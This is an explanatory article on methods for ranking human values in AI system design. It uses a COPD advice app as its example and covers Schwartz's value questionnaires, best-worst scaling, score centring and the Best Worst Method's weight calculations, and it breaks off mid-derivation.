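# Ranking Values for Machine Decisions: Value Questionnaires and the Best Worst Method

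## What does it mean to rank values for a machine?

Ranking values for a machine means deciding in advance which of the things people care about should come first when the machine cannot satisfy them all. Psychologists, survey researchers and decision analysts have developed ways to measure such priorities in people, mostly for other purposes, and some designers of AI systems have used these methods.

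An app named Aerial illustrates the need to rank values. It serves people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose symptoms can flare up and put a patient in hospital. Patients answer twelve questions and use three sensors to measure their blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A statistical model uses the answers and readings to calculate the probability of a flare-up, and a second component turns that probability into advice. The app offers tips on breathing techniques, spreading one's energy over the day or taking extra puffs of medication if the patient's condition has worsened slightly, and advises contacting a healthcare professional immediately if it has worsened markedly.

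A threshold separates the two, and the probability alone does not determine where it should be. If the designers set it low, the app sends many people to the doctor who would have managed at home, and surgeries fill up. If they set it high, some patients get help too late. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) used Aerial as their test case and focused on three considerations: the patient's well-being, the patient's autonomy and the pressure on healthcare. They expect home care to increase autonomy, though a patient who stays at home for long may feel unsupported and overwhelmed. Whoever sets the threshold implicitly ranks these considerations.

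### Values, conflicts and priorities

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) gives the usual definition of a value in technology design, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Its examples range from friendship to morning tea. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) defines values more strictly, as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to desirable goals and hold across situations, unlike attitudes and norms, which concern particular actions or objects. Autonomy and well-being are values under both definitions. "Pressure on healthcare" is an awkward case because nobody wants more of it. The value behind it is presumably a health service with room for everyone who needs it. A questionnaire would have to word it that way, or a high score could mean two opposite things.

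A value also differs from a preference. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. In practice, a preference is often a person's choice between two outputs of a model. A patient who prefers "stay at home" to "see the doctor" may want independence, hate waiting rooms or worry about overworked staff, and the choice alone does not show which. The sample ends in 2024 and leans towards papers that rely on preferences, because it was built from papers citing four well-known works, three of which describe training models on human feedback, but the distinction holds however many papers ignore it.

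A value conflict arises when no available option fully serves all the relevant values. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times, never in a single act. Aerial gives one piece of advice at a time, so it cannot resolve a conflict this way.

"Available" matters in that definition because designers can sometimes add an option. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (Van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019) says designers can respond to a conflict by changing the design to accommodate both values or by deciding which value takes priority. Its case is the smart meter, which records a household's energy use and transmits the readings. The Dutch rollout slipped by several years after its planners neglected privacy. Techniques that collect less personal data can ease the conflict between privacy and efficiency without anyone having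 to decide which matters more, so designers need to rank the two values only if some conflict remains.

A value priority is the importance a person gives to one value relative to the others, and a person's value profile is the full set of these priorities. Two COPD patients may both care a good deal about autonomy but want different advice, because one ranks well-being above autonomy and the other ranks it below. According to Schwartz, this relative importance guides behaviour, since almost any act bears on more than one value.

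People's priorities are facts about them, so *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) classes measuring them as descriptive ethics, the study of which principles people actually hold. If a survey found that COPD patients put autonomy first, Aerial's designers would still need an argument that the app ought to follow that priority.

### Identifying, specifying and ranking

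Ranking is the third step. Someone first has to find out which values are relevant (identification) and then decide what each one means for the system (specification).

Ziegfeld and colleagues identified ten values for Aerial in a small pilot workshop, including privacy, fairness and tradition. To specify values, they start from a scheme by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel that moves from the abstract to the concrete. Well-being is the value at the top, followed by a norm for the domain, such as minimizing shortness of breath, and then a design requirement, such as an app that calculates the probability of a flare-up. The same word can lead to quite different requirements in different domains. Autonomy may mean freedom of speech in journalism, while in healthcare it tends to mean a say in one's own treatment.

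Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the ranking. A value that nobody identified gets no weight. If autonomy is specified vaguely, two patients who both put it first may have ranked different things, one thinking of having a say in her treatment and the other of being left alone by doctors.

Researchers use different names for ranking values. Ziegfeld and colleagues count it as part of specification. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* treats it as a separate task, "value preferences estimation", which begins once the set of relevant values is given. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) writes of "value system estimation" and adds the task of aggregation, which finds the value system that best represents a group. Keeping ranking separate is useful because the well-known instruments only rank values. Each starts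 from a finished list and cannot show that a value is missing from it.

### Ratings, rankings, weights and trade-off rates

People can express priorities in several forms, which are not interchangeable even though they look it. Here are one imaginary patient's answers, where "available care" means low pressure on the health service.

| Form | The patient's answer | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
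| Rating, 1 to 7 | Well-being 7, autonomy 6, available care 4 | The importance of each value by itself |
| Ranking | Well-being, then autonomy, then available care | The order |
| Weights | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | Each value's share of importance; the shares add up to 1 |
| Trade-off rate | One extra doctor's visit for each breathless day avoided | How much of one value she would give up for a stated gain in another |

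*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) says that ratings give absolute importance and rankings give relative importance. A patient can rate all three values 7, and van de Kaa and colleagues note that many values do look important when people consider them in isolation. Three equal ratings would not help place Aerial's threshold. A ranking forces an order, but it does so even when a patient holds two values exactly equal, and it does not show whether she cares much about any of them.

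What one may conclude from the numbers depends on the type of scale. The standard classification is that of the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, who sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. (Besides the types that follow he had a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, as on football shirts.)

An ordinal scale shows only order. The hardness scale for minerals is an example, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero point is a convention. In Celsius, for example, a day at 20 degrees is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10, but not twice as warm. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, and it is the only one of the three on which "twice as much" makes sense.

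The patient's ranking is ordinal. Her ratings are at least ordinal, and researchers often treat them as interval data when they take averages. This treatment needs justification. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that on a seven-point agreement scale there is no obvious reason why the difference between 5 and 6 should equal the difference between 6 and 7. Using weights requires a stronger assumption, that importance can be measured on a ratio scale, because giving well-being 0.6 and autonomy 0.3 means treating well-being as twice as important.

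So dividing each rating by the total is not a safe way to turn ratings into weights. The patient's ratings of 7, 6 and 4 add up to 17, which would give weights of about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24. If the researcher had numbered the same seven boxes from −3 to +3, the same ticks would give ratings of 3, 2 and 0, and weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Available care would then have no effect on the decision, only because the labels had changed.

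Not everyone accepts the classification as a set of binding rules. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use the classification ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. This dispute is largely about how the classification should guide the choice of statistics, and its outcome doesn't affect the vanishing weight, which follows from arithmetic.

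Even proper weights give a trade-off rate only once the range of each scale is fixed. Suppose the designers score well-being from 20 breathless days a year (worst) to none (best), and autonomy from ten compulsory doctor's visits a year to none, with equal steps along each range, and then add up the weighted scores. If well-being has a weight of 0.6 and autonomy 0.3, one breathless day counts for 0.6/20 = 0.03 and one visit for 0.3/10 = 0.03, so the patient would accept one visit to avoid one breathless day. If the well-being range covers only ten days, a breathless day counts for 0.06, and with the same weights she would accept two visits.

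### Three instruments that are easy to confuse

Schwartz developed two psychological questionnaires to measure the basic values in his theory, originally ten broad ones such as security, benevolence and self-direction, which he thinks are likely to be universal. The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), which exists in 43 languages, asks people to rate value words as guiding principles in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) asks how similar they are to people described in short portraits. Researchers use the results to compare people and to relate values to attitudes and behaviour. Schwartz left specific contexts out of the questions because his theory treats values as holding across situations. A COPD patient's SVS answers can therefore indicate how important self-direction, the nearest value on the list to autonomy, is to them in general, but not how it applies to their dealings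 with doctors.

Jordan Louviere devised best–worst scaling for survey research in 1987. Respondents see a small set of items, pick the most and the least important, and repeat this with other sets. Aizaki, Nakatani and Sato, in *Best–Worst Scaling*, describe it as a way to find out the relative importance of items. They say researchers developed it to extend discrete choice experiments, which are surveys in which people choose between described alternatives. Marketing and health researchers have used it widely.

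The Best Worst Method (BWM) comes from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. Jafar Rezaei of Delft University of Technology introduced it in a 2015 paper, *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*, for choosing the best of several alternatives using several criteria. The decision-maker names the most and the least important criterion and compares all the others with those two, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights for the criteria. Rezaei tested the method on the choice of a mobile phone.

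Best–worst scaling and BWM are easy to confuse because their names are similar, and in both, as in the SVS, people pick out the most and least important items. SVS respondents do this first, then use the two values as anchors for rating the rest. In best–worst scaling, respondents make many such picks, which are the data, while in BWM the decision-maker picks one pair and the information comes from how strongly they prefer one criterion to another.

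None of the three was designed to instruct a machine. BWM comes closest, since its output is used to choose between alternatives. But its weights come from a decision-maker considering a particular decision, and Aerial would apply one set of weights to patients and circumstances that nobody considered when making the comparisons.

### Value sensitive design

Rankings of this kind entered technology through value sensitive design, which accounts for human values throughout the design process. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her associates developed the approach, and the philosopher Brey (2009) stresses that it belongs to computer science, not ethics.

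The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. In conceptual work, they identify whom a system affects, including people who never use it, and which values are at stake. In empirical work, they study how those people prioritise competing values and whether what they do matches what they say. In technical work, they examine which values a given mechanism supports or hinders. In one project Friedman and colleagues report, a team redesigned a web browser so that users could give informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a computer. While evaluating its designs, the team added a further criterion, minimal distraction, because users who face constant requests for consent may start to answer by rote.

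The same account mentions an early case of a value ranking built into software, a notification service for people who work together remotely. In this service, one person's desire for privacy overrides the others' desire to know what she is doing. The service doesn't weigh the two values, so privacy wins however much awareness the group loses. Friedman and colleagues ask more generally whether moral values should have greater weight than other values or even trump them. A programmer would have to implement these options differently, because a value with greater weight can still lose to a large enough gain in another value.

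Van de Kaa and colleagues introduced numerical weights. They observed that researchers had often identified the values at stake in a technology but seldom ranked them, so they proposed ranking them with BWM and tested the method on smart meters. They also allowed for minimum requirements, for instance where the law protects a value, in which case the weights apply only above the minimum.

Ziegfeld and colleagues object that many such instruments give little insight into how people justify their judgements, which is one reason they ran workshops instead. The objection has some force in Aerial's case. One patient may put autonomy last because she trusts her doctor, and another because she lives alone and is frightened at night. Their rankings are identical, but it is far from obvious that the app should give them the same advice.

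## How do questionnaires measure which values matter most to a person?

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach measured values by having people rank them. In the survey he published in 1973, respondents rank 18 goals, such as freedom, equality, salvation and a comfortable life, and then 18 ways of behaving, such as being honest, obedient or ambitious. *Review of Best-Worst Scaling Method* notes that people often struggle to rank more than seven items, and that long rankings tend to change when people repeat them. Most respondents can presumably tell which of 18 values belong at the top and the bottom, but placing cheerfulness ninth rather than tenth is closer to guesswork.

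Schwartz criticized Rokeach's lists further in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which he wrote for the European Social Survey. He argued that the lists leave out power and tradition, that no theory guided the choice of words, and that people with little schooling find the words too abstract.

Answers to concrete questions can depend on current circumstances as well as on a person's values. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked people to choose between goals for their country, and classed those who put economic and physical security first as materialists. One of his goals was "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites researchers who replaced it with "creating more jobs" and found that the jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment was high, while the prices version produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz therefore wanted questions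 about goals that matter in almost any situation.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten values from three things that all people have to manage: their biological needs, their dealings with one another, and the survival of their groups. Conformity, for example, is on the list because groups fall apart if people never restrain impulses that hurt others.

| Value | Central goal | Narrower values in the 2012 version |
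|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern for equality and justice; nature; tolerance |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break social norms | Rules; interpersonal conformity |
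| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal; societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |

The 2012 version has two more values, humility and "face" (protecting one's public image), which brings the total to 19.

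The rows follow the order of a circle, so the last row adjoins the first. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both. Someone who pursues personal success also tends to gain status, so achievement sits next to power. Values on opposite sides conflict, because acts that serve one tend to hinder the other. Pursuing success leaves less time for people who need help, so achievement sits opposite benevolence.

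Two main oppositions summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz believes that people everywhere experience these two conflicts, but the theory does not imply that they should favour either side.

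Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* explains that benevolence and conformity need separate scores because either can motivate the same act. A man might help his neighbour out of benevolence, because he cares about her, or out of conformity, to avoid being thought rude.

Researchers check the circle with multidimensional scaling, which uses the correlations between questionnaire items to place each item as a point on a map. Two points lie close together if people who rate one item highly tend to rate the other highly too. The results support the theory if the items for each value occupy a separate region and the regions follow the predicted order. Schwartz reports support from 210 samples in 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. Students and schoolteachers made up most of the samples, and only 16 represented a whole country or region.

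The circle also implies a pattern in how values correlate with other characteristics. If a characteristic correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall in both directions around the circle. Age roughly followed this pattern in a representative sample of 5,867 Italians. Its correlation with tradition was 0.26. In one direction, the correlation fell to 0.14 for benevolence, 0.13 for universalism, −0.16 for self-direction, −0.29 for stimulation and −0.35 for hedonism, the lowest point. Continuing around the circle, it rose to −0.24 for achievement, −0.07 for power and 0.24 for security.

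The list of ten values might still be incomplete. Researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought their own culture needed, but these behaved like items for the existing values, and none suggested an eleventh value. Schwartz concedes that nobody can prove a list of values complete.

The designers of Aerial, the app for lung patients, care about patients' well-being, but the closest SVS item is health, which Schwartz assigned to security. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) examined maps from 255 samples and found the health item far from security in 45% of them. They suspect that the item's meaning varies across cultures. A patient's security score would therefore be a poor measure of how much she cares about her lungs.

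The same work introduced the 19 narrower values. Schwartz had held from the start that values shade into one another like colours, so the number of divisions depends on what is useful. Narrower values can show which part of a broader value accounts for a finding. For example, a single security score would have hidden a difference found in Italy, Spain and Germany, where people who cared about the stability of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but concern for one's own safety did not predict such views.

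To test the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues gave a new questionnaire to 6,059 people in ten countries. In 80% of their 15 samples, at least 17 of the values had a region of their own on the map. One part of the predicted order was wrong. Benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples, apart from one component of universalism in three of them. The swap matters little because both values belong to self-transcendence. The fit is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers dropped nine of the 57 items after seeing how they performed in the same data.

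### The Schwartz Value Survey, step by step

The SVS lists 57 words or short phrases, each followed by an explanation in brackets, and splits them into two lists. "Creativity", for example, comes with "uniqueness, imagination". The rating scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the points in between have no labels. The scale has more positive points than negative ones because people in Schwartz's pretests mostly used the positive side, and the extra points there let them make finer distinctions.

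Lee, Soutar and Louviere describe in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values* how SVS respondents first set two anchors. They rate the item most important to them, then choose the item they most oppose and give it −1. If they oppose none, they choose the least important item and give it 0 or 1. Because respondents must read the whole list before answering anything, Schwartz considers the SVS problematic online.

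The researcher then averages the ratings of the items that belong to each value. Hedonism has three items: pleasure, enjoying life and self-indulgence. A patient who rates them 5, 6 and 1 gets a hedonism score of 4. Universalism has eight items, and averaging instead of summing keeps it from outscoring hedonism just because it has more. The ten scores use only the 46 items whose meaning Schwartz found to be nearly the same in different countries.

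The average can hide differences between a person's ratings. This patient likes enjoying herself but dislikes self-indulgence, and someone who gave three ratings of 4 would have the same score.

### Portraits instead of words

People with little or no schooling find the SVS difficult, so Schwartz developed the PVQ, which never uses the word "value". One portrait describes a man who likes doing things in his own original way: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him." Respondents answer the question "How much like you is this person?" by ticking one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The researcher infers that someone who feels similar to this man values self-direction. Women get the same portraits with female pronouns.

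The respondent judges how much the man in the portrait resembles her, so that her attention stays on the few things in the portrait. If she were asked how much she resembles him, she might think about everything she knows about herself, find most of it missing from two short sentences, and overlook the one thing they have in common.

Schwartz and his collaborators simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every portrait. The approach assumes that people can recognise their values in somebody else even if they have never put those values into words. The SVS makes the stronger assumption that people already have words for their values and can report on them accurately.

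The PVQ comes in several versions. The European Social Survey uses one with 21 portraits, two for each value and a third for universalism. The revised form, the PVQ-RR, measures the 19 narrower values with three single-sentence portraits each. The older portraits had two sentences, and a respondent might identify with one but not the other. For example, someone who wants success but hates showing off has no good answer to a portrait of a woman to whom success is important and who likes to impress other people.

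Schwartz compared the four questionnaires on a number of criteria, including these:

| | SVS | PVQ, 40 items | PVQ, 21 items | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 40 | 21 | 57 |
| Minutes needed (90% of respondents) | 10–20 | 4–8 | 2–5 | 4–8 |
| Average reliability of the ten values | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Samples in which all ten values separated on the map | 30% | 44% | 79% | 80% |

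The PVQ-RR does best overall, but the 79% for the 21-item version is hard to compare with the other results. That figure comes from the European Social Survey, whose samples all had more than 1,000 respondents from relatively developed countries. The other questionnaires mostly went to groups of 150 to 300 people in both richer and poorer countries. Schwartz notes that the values separate better in large samples and in more developed countries.

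### How far to trust a score

The reliability figures in the table are values of Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 the more consistently people answer the items for the same value. Researchers often look for at least 0.7, and three of the four questionnaires fall short. Schwartz accepted this when he designed them, choosing items that cover different sides of a value. The power items, for example, ask about both wealth and authority, and a person may want one without the other. Three near-identical questions about wealth would have given a higher alpha but a narrower measure. The PVQ-RR partly avoids this trade-off because each of its 19 values is narrowly defined.

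Another check is to ask the same people twice. Israeli students repeated the PVQ after two weeks and German students after six. The correlations between first and second answers ranged from 0.62 (benevolence, Germany) to 0.88 (security, Israel). Self-direction, the value closest to a patient's autonomy, was among the less stable, at 0.66 and 0.70.

Israeli students also filled in both the SVS and the PVQ. The two scores for each value correlated more strongly with each other than with any score for a different value, so the questionnaires seem to measure the same ten values. But these correlations ranged from only 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. At 0.44, one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

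The group averages from the SVS and the PVQ agreed far better, with a correlation across the ten values of 0.95 among these students and 0.99 in a German student sample. This is partly because most groups have similar averages. The Psychologist reports that Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that people in different cultures consistently rate benevolence, universalism and self-direction as most important. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) describes a similar average order in most societies but substantial differences between individuals. Designers can therefore estimate the average priorities of a thousand patients more reliably than they can set an app for one patient from one questionnaire.

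People could also claim values they do not hold. Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel that found no relation between people's tendency to present themselves in a good light and how important they said the values were. Scores also differ between groups in expected ways. On the six-point scale, Israeli students of economics and business averaged 3.54 for power and humanities students averaged 2.66, although the samples were small (47 and 36 students). These comparisons do not show how well scores predict what a person does in a particular situation.

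### Centring

Some people rate nearly everything as very important, while others stay around the middle of the scale. Suppose one patient rates well-being, autonomy and available care 6, 5 and 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. Their averages are 5 and 3, and subtracting each patient's average from her ratings leaves +1, 0 and −1 in both cases.

This step, called centring, removes differences in rating habits. If the second patient is sparing with high marks, her raw 4 for well-being and the first patient's raw 4 for available care mean different things. After centring, both patients put well-being one point above their personal average. In a real questionnaire, the researcher subtracts the average of all the items, which reflects a person's rating habits better than the average of three answers.

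Centring discards the overall level of a person's ratings. The second patient may really care less about all three values, but we can't tell from her ratings, and centring gives her the same scores as the first patient. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who warn that the procedure may remove true differences from the data. Schwartz defends the correction because he holds that relative importance is what guides behaviour. That is a good reason for centring when the aim is to explain which of two values a person will act on, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn how much a person would mind losing out on both.

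Centring doesn't change the spread of the ratings, so a third patient who answers 7, 4 and 1 ends up with +3, 0 and −3. Researchers could also equalise the spread by dividing by each person's standard deviation, but Schwartz advises against it. He thinks differences in spread are real and show that some people distinguish more sharply between their values. He also points out that dividing multiplies the effect of errors in single answers. His most common correction is to keep the raw ratings and hold each person's average constant statistically when relating values to something else.

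Centred scores are also unsuitable for some analyses. A person's centred ratings always add up to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. This creates negative correlations that may not reflect her values. With only two values, for example, the centred scores would always be exact opposites. Schwartz and colleagues therefore used centred scores for averages and simple correlations, and uncentred ratings to test the structure of the circle.

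Readers of published tables may not notice the centring. In the 2012 study, the researchers added the overall average of 4.26 back to the centred scores, so the results look like ordinary ratings on a six-point scale. Caring for people close to oneself scored 5.41, which is 1.15 above the average, and control of resources scored 3.05, which is 1.21 below it.

### Best–worst scaling

Another solution is to drop the rating scale. In best–worst scaling, respondents instead pick the most and least important items from a set. With five items, these two choices settle seven of the ten possible pairs, because the best item ranks above the other four and the worst also ranks below the three in the middle.

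The sets must give every item a fair comparison. If benevolence always appeared with power, people would easily choose it over power each time, which would inflate its score. Researchers prevent this with a balanced incomplete block design, in which every item appears equally often, and equally often with every other item. For seven items, A to G, the sets ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC meet these conditions, since each letter appears three times and each pair of letters appears together exactly once.

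An item's score is usually the number of times a person picked it as best, minus the number of times she picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. If autonomy appears six times and she picks it three times as most important and once as least important, its score is (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. As Soutar (2021) explains, a score of 1 means that she always picked the item as best, and −1 means that she always picked it as worst. A score of 0 can mean either that she never picked the item or that she picked it equally often as best and as worst.

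Soutar adds that this simple score has little bias and is generally safe to use. An alternative takes the square root of the ratio of best picks to worst picks. It is more laborious, but he says it has "ratio-type properties", which would matter to anyone using the scores as weights.

### Ratings against best–worst choices

Lee and colleagues tested whether best–worst scaling could replace the SVS. They recruited members of an online consumer panel in Western Australia for a study of travel plans and randomly assigned them to one of two questionnaires. The SVS was completed by 202 people, while 404 did a best–worst task with the same values. Each entry in the task combined three SVS items, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence.

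The best–worst task had eleven sets of six entries. Each entry appeared in six sets, and each pair of entries appeared together in three. This design requires eleven entries, but the published account lists only ten values. The researchers probably split universalism in two, because one entry on the sample screen covers only its nature side. They also used a complementary design, in which each entry appeared five times.

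| Value | Average SVS rating (−1 to 7) | Average best–worst score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.51 | 0.40 |
| Universalism | 4.36 | 0.13 |
| Security | 4.36 | 0.06 |
| Self-direction | 4.36 | 0.18 |
| Conformity | 4.36 | 0.13 |
| Achievement | 4.14 | −0.03 |
| Hedonism | 3.58 | −0.02 |
| Stimulation | 3.29 | −0.09 |
| Tradition | 2.97 | −0.22 |
| Power | 1.89 | −0.55 |

Four of the ten average ratings were 4.36, so the SVS could not rank universalism, security, self-direction and conformity against each other for this group. The best–worst scores separate some of them. With 404 respondents and a standard deviation of about 0.4, an average is uncertain by about 0.02, so the gap between self-direction (0.18) and security (0.06) is probably real. Universalism and conformity are still tied. Both methods put benevolence first and stimulation, tradition and power last.

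Lee and colleagues then drew a map of the values from each set of answers and compared the order of the values around each map with the order in Schwartz's theory. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.73 for the SVS and 0.99 for the best–worst task. In the theory, achievement and security are on either side of power, but on the SVS map they were on the opposite side of the circle from it.

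The comparison slightly favoured the best–worst task. Twice as many people did it, and it used the words that had most often fallen in the predicted region in 185 earlier studies, while the SVS group rated the full list. Forced choice also lowers the correlations between values, as centring does. This might help spread the values over the map, but it cannot by itself put ten of them in the predicted order, so the 0.99 is still impressive.

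The results for behaviour were less one-sided. Respondents said how often they did 20 things, two for each of the ten values, which gives 200 possible correlations between values and behaviours. With raw SVS ratings, 111 of these were statistically significant, but 86 of those linked a value to a behaviour assigned to a different value. One would expect this if some people choose high numbers on every question, whether it concerns values or habits.

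Controlling for each person's average rating cut the number of misplaced correlations from 86 to 20, while the best–worst scores produced 28. Some of these are harmless, since neighbouring values should go with similar behaviour. Excluding neighbours left 7 for the corrected ratings and 8 for the best–worst scores. If each value has two neighbours, 140 of the 200 correlations remain, and about seven of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The corrected ratings and best–worst scores were about equally good here, but the raw ratings were much worse, which matters for anyone who uses SVS answers without correcting them.

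The best–worst version also took 12 minutes less on average. The two questionnaires differed only in how they measured values, so that difference must account for the time saved. This could be the deciding advantage for patients who are already filling in symptom questions.

Lee, Soutar and Louviere reported in *The best-worst scaling approach* (*Journal of Personality Assessment*, 2008) that, in a series of samples, the method reproduced Schwartz's structure and the expected links with behaviour, ethnocentrism and environmental tourism, and again took less time than the SVS. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, including Schwartz, extended it to the 19 narrower values in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (2019). Three studies with 784, 439 and 383 participants supported the refined theory, for which all earlier evidence had come from the PVQ-RR.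 They also supported adding a new value, animal welfare.

Other comparisons found differences between the methods that were smaller or harder to judge. *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities* sorted people into groups with similar values, and ratings and best–worst choices suggested very similar sets of four groups. *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures* related values to what people in four countries want from a holiday, and best–worst scaling produced a larger number of significant correlations. A larger number is not always better, as the 111 correlations from the raw ratings show. Lee, Soutar and Louviere took part in all of these studies, so results from researchers with no stake in the method would add more than another study by the same team.

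### What forced choice leaves out

Best–worst choices do not record how highly a person rates the values overall. The patient who rates three values 6, 5 and 4 would make the same choices as the patient who rates them 4, 3 and 2. Ratings keep this information, because a researcher can centre them and still go back to the originals. Lee and colleagues say that their best–worst scores matched the corrected ratings "without any loss of information", but this is true only in the sense that they did not have to process the answers afterwards.

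A forced choice also makes respondents pick a least important value even if they oppose none of them. In the SVS, a person who is opposed to power can give it −1, and a person who just cares less about it than about other things can give it 3. In a best–worst task, both would pick it as least important, so the group's average of −0.55 for power doesn't show whether these Australians dislike power or just like everything else more. Each score also depends on which other items are listed. If the researcher adds an item that nearly everyone loves, respondents pick the other items as most important less often and those items' scores fall, even though nobody's values have changed.

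Best–worst choices reveal little about strength of preference either, at least for one person. If a respondent consistently ranks A to G in alphabetical order, the seven sets of three give the items scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67 and −1. The design makes these steps equal even if she cares enormously about A and hardly at all about the rest, so her scores show only the order of her preferences. Averages over many people carry more information, because a narrow preference will divide a group more evenly than a strong one.

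*Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008) describes studies that measured how strongly each person preferred some of Schwartz's ten values to others. On each screen, respondents saw two values and indicated how much more important one was than the other. Everyone had to judge all 45 possible pairs.

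## How does the Best Worst Method turn comparisons into weights?

Judging every pair of Schwartz's 19 narrower values would take 171 comparisons, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, a decision-maker must compare every pair of criteria and say how many times as important one is as the other. A calculation then turns the answers into weights.

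Rezaei's Best Worst Method (BWM) produces the same kind of weights from 2n − 3 comparisons for n criteria, because every comparison involves the most or the least important criterion. That is 17 comparisons for ten values and 35 for 19.

### The five steps

*Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026) reviews the method's first decade and sets out its five steps. Here is how an imaginary patient might go through them for Aerial, the app for people with COPD.

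1. List the criteria. Hers are well-being, autonomy and available care (low pressure on the health service).
2. Name the most important ("best") and the least important ("worst") criterion. She picks well-being as best and available care as worst.
3. Compare the best criterion with all the others, using whole numbers from 1 to 9. On Saaty's scale, 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with the even numbers in between. She gives well-being a 2 over autonomy and an 8 over available care.
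4. Compare all the others with the worst criterion on the same scale. She gives autonomy a 5 over available care.
5. Calculate the weights that fit these answers as closely as possible.

The calculation treats the numbers as ratios, so an 8 means that well-being is eight times as important as available care.

Steps 3 and 4 each contain n − 1 comparisons, but the one between best and worst appears in both, so the patient makes 2n − 3 comparisons in total. Step 3 alone would be enough to determine the weights. If well-being is 2 times as important as autonomy and 8 times as important as available care, the three weights must be in the proportion 8 : 4 : 1. Step 4 adds a comparison for each criterion other than the best and the worst, which makes it possible to check the answers for consistency. The proportion 8 : 4 : 1 implies that autonomy is 4 times as important as available care, but the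 patient said 5.

Some older methods collect only n − 1 answers and therefore cannot detect such a contradiction. AHP can detect more contradictions than BWM, but it asks more questions when there are more than three values. With three values, both methods need three comparisons, so BWM saves Aerial's patient no effort. It would save her one comparison with four values and 28 with ten.

Rezaei suggests beginning with the comparison between best and worst because it sets the range for all the other answers. AHP has no such starting point. Someone might rate criterion A at 9 over B and 9 over C, then realise that C matters less than B. The scale stops at 9, so she has to lower her first answer and perhaps change others to match.

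### Two ways to calculate the weights

The best criterion has weight $w_B$, the worst has weight $w_W$, and any criterion j has weight $w_j$. The decision-maker rates the importance of the best criterion relative to j as $a_{Bj}$, and the importance of j relative to the worst as $a_{jW}$. Her rating of the best relative to the worst is $a_{BW}$. If her answers were perfectly consistent, some set of weights would satisfy $w_B/w_j = a_{Bj}$ and $w_j/w_W = a_{jW}$ for every criterion.

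Real answers seldom fit perfectly, so Rezaei's original model from 2015 looks for the weights that make the largest misfit, ξ (the Greek letter xi), as small as possible. The weights must add up to 1, none may be negative, and for every criterion j:

$$|w_B/w_j - a_{Bj}| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad |w_j/w_W - a_{jW}| \le \xi$$

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a misfit counts, not its direction. This model is nonlinear because it divides one unknown weight by another. In 2016 Rezaei proposed a linear model, which multiplies out the fractions and is easier to solve:

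$$|w_B - a_{Bj} w_j| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad |w_j - a_{jW} w_W| \le \xi$$

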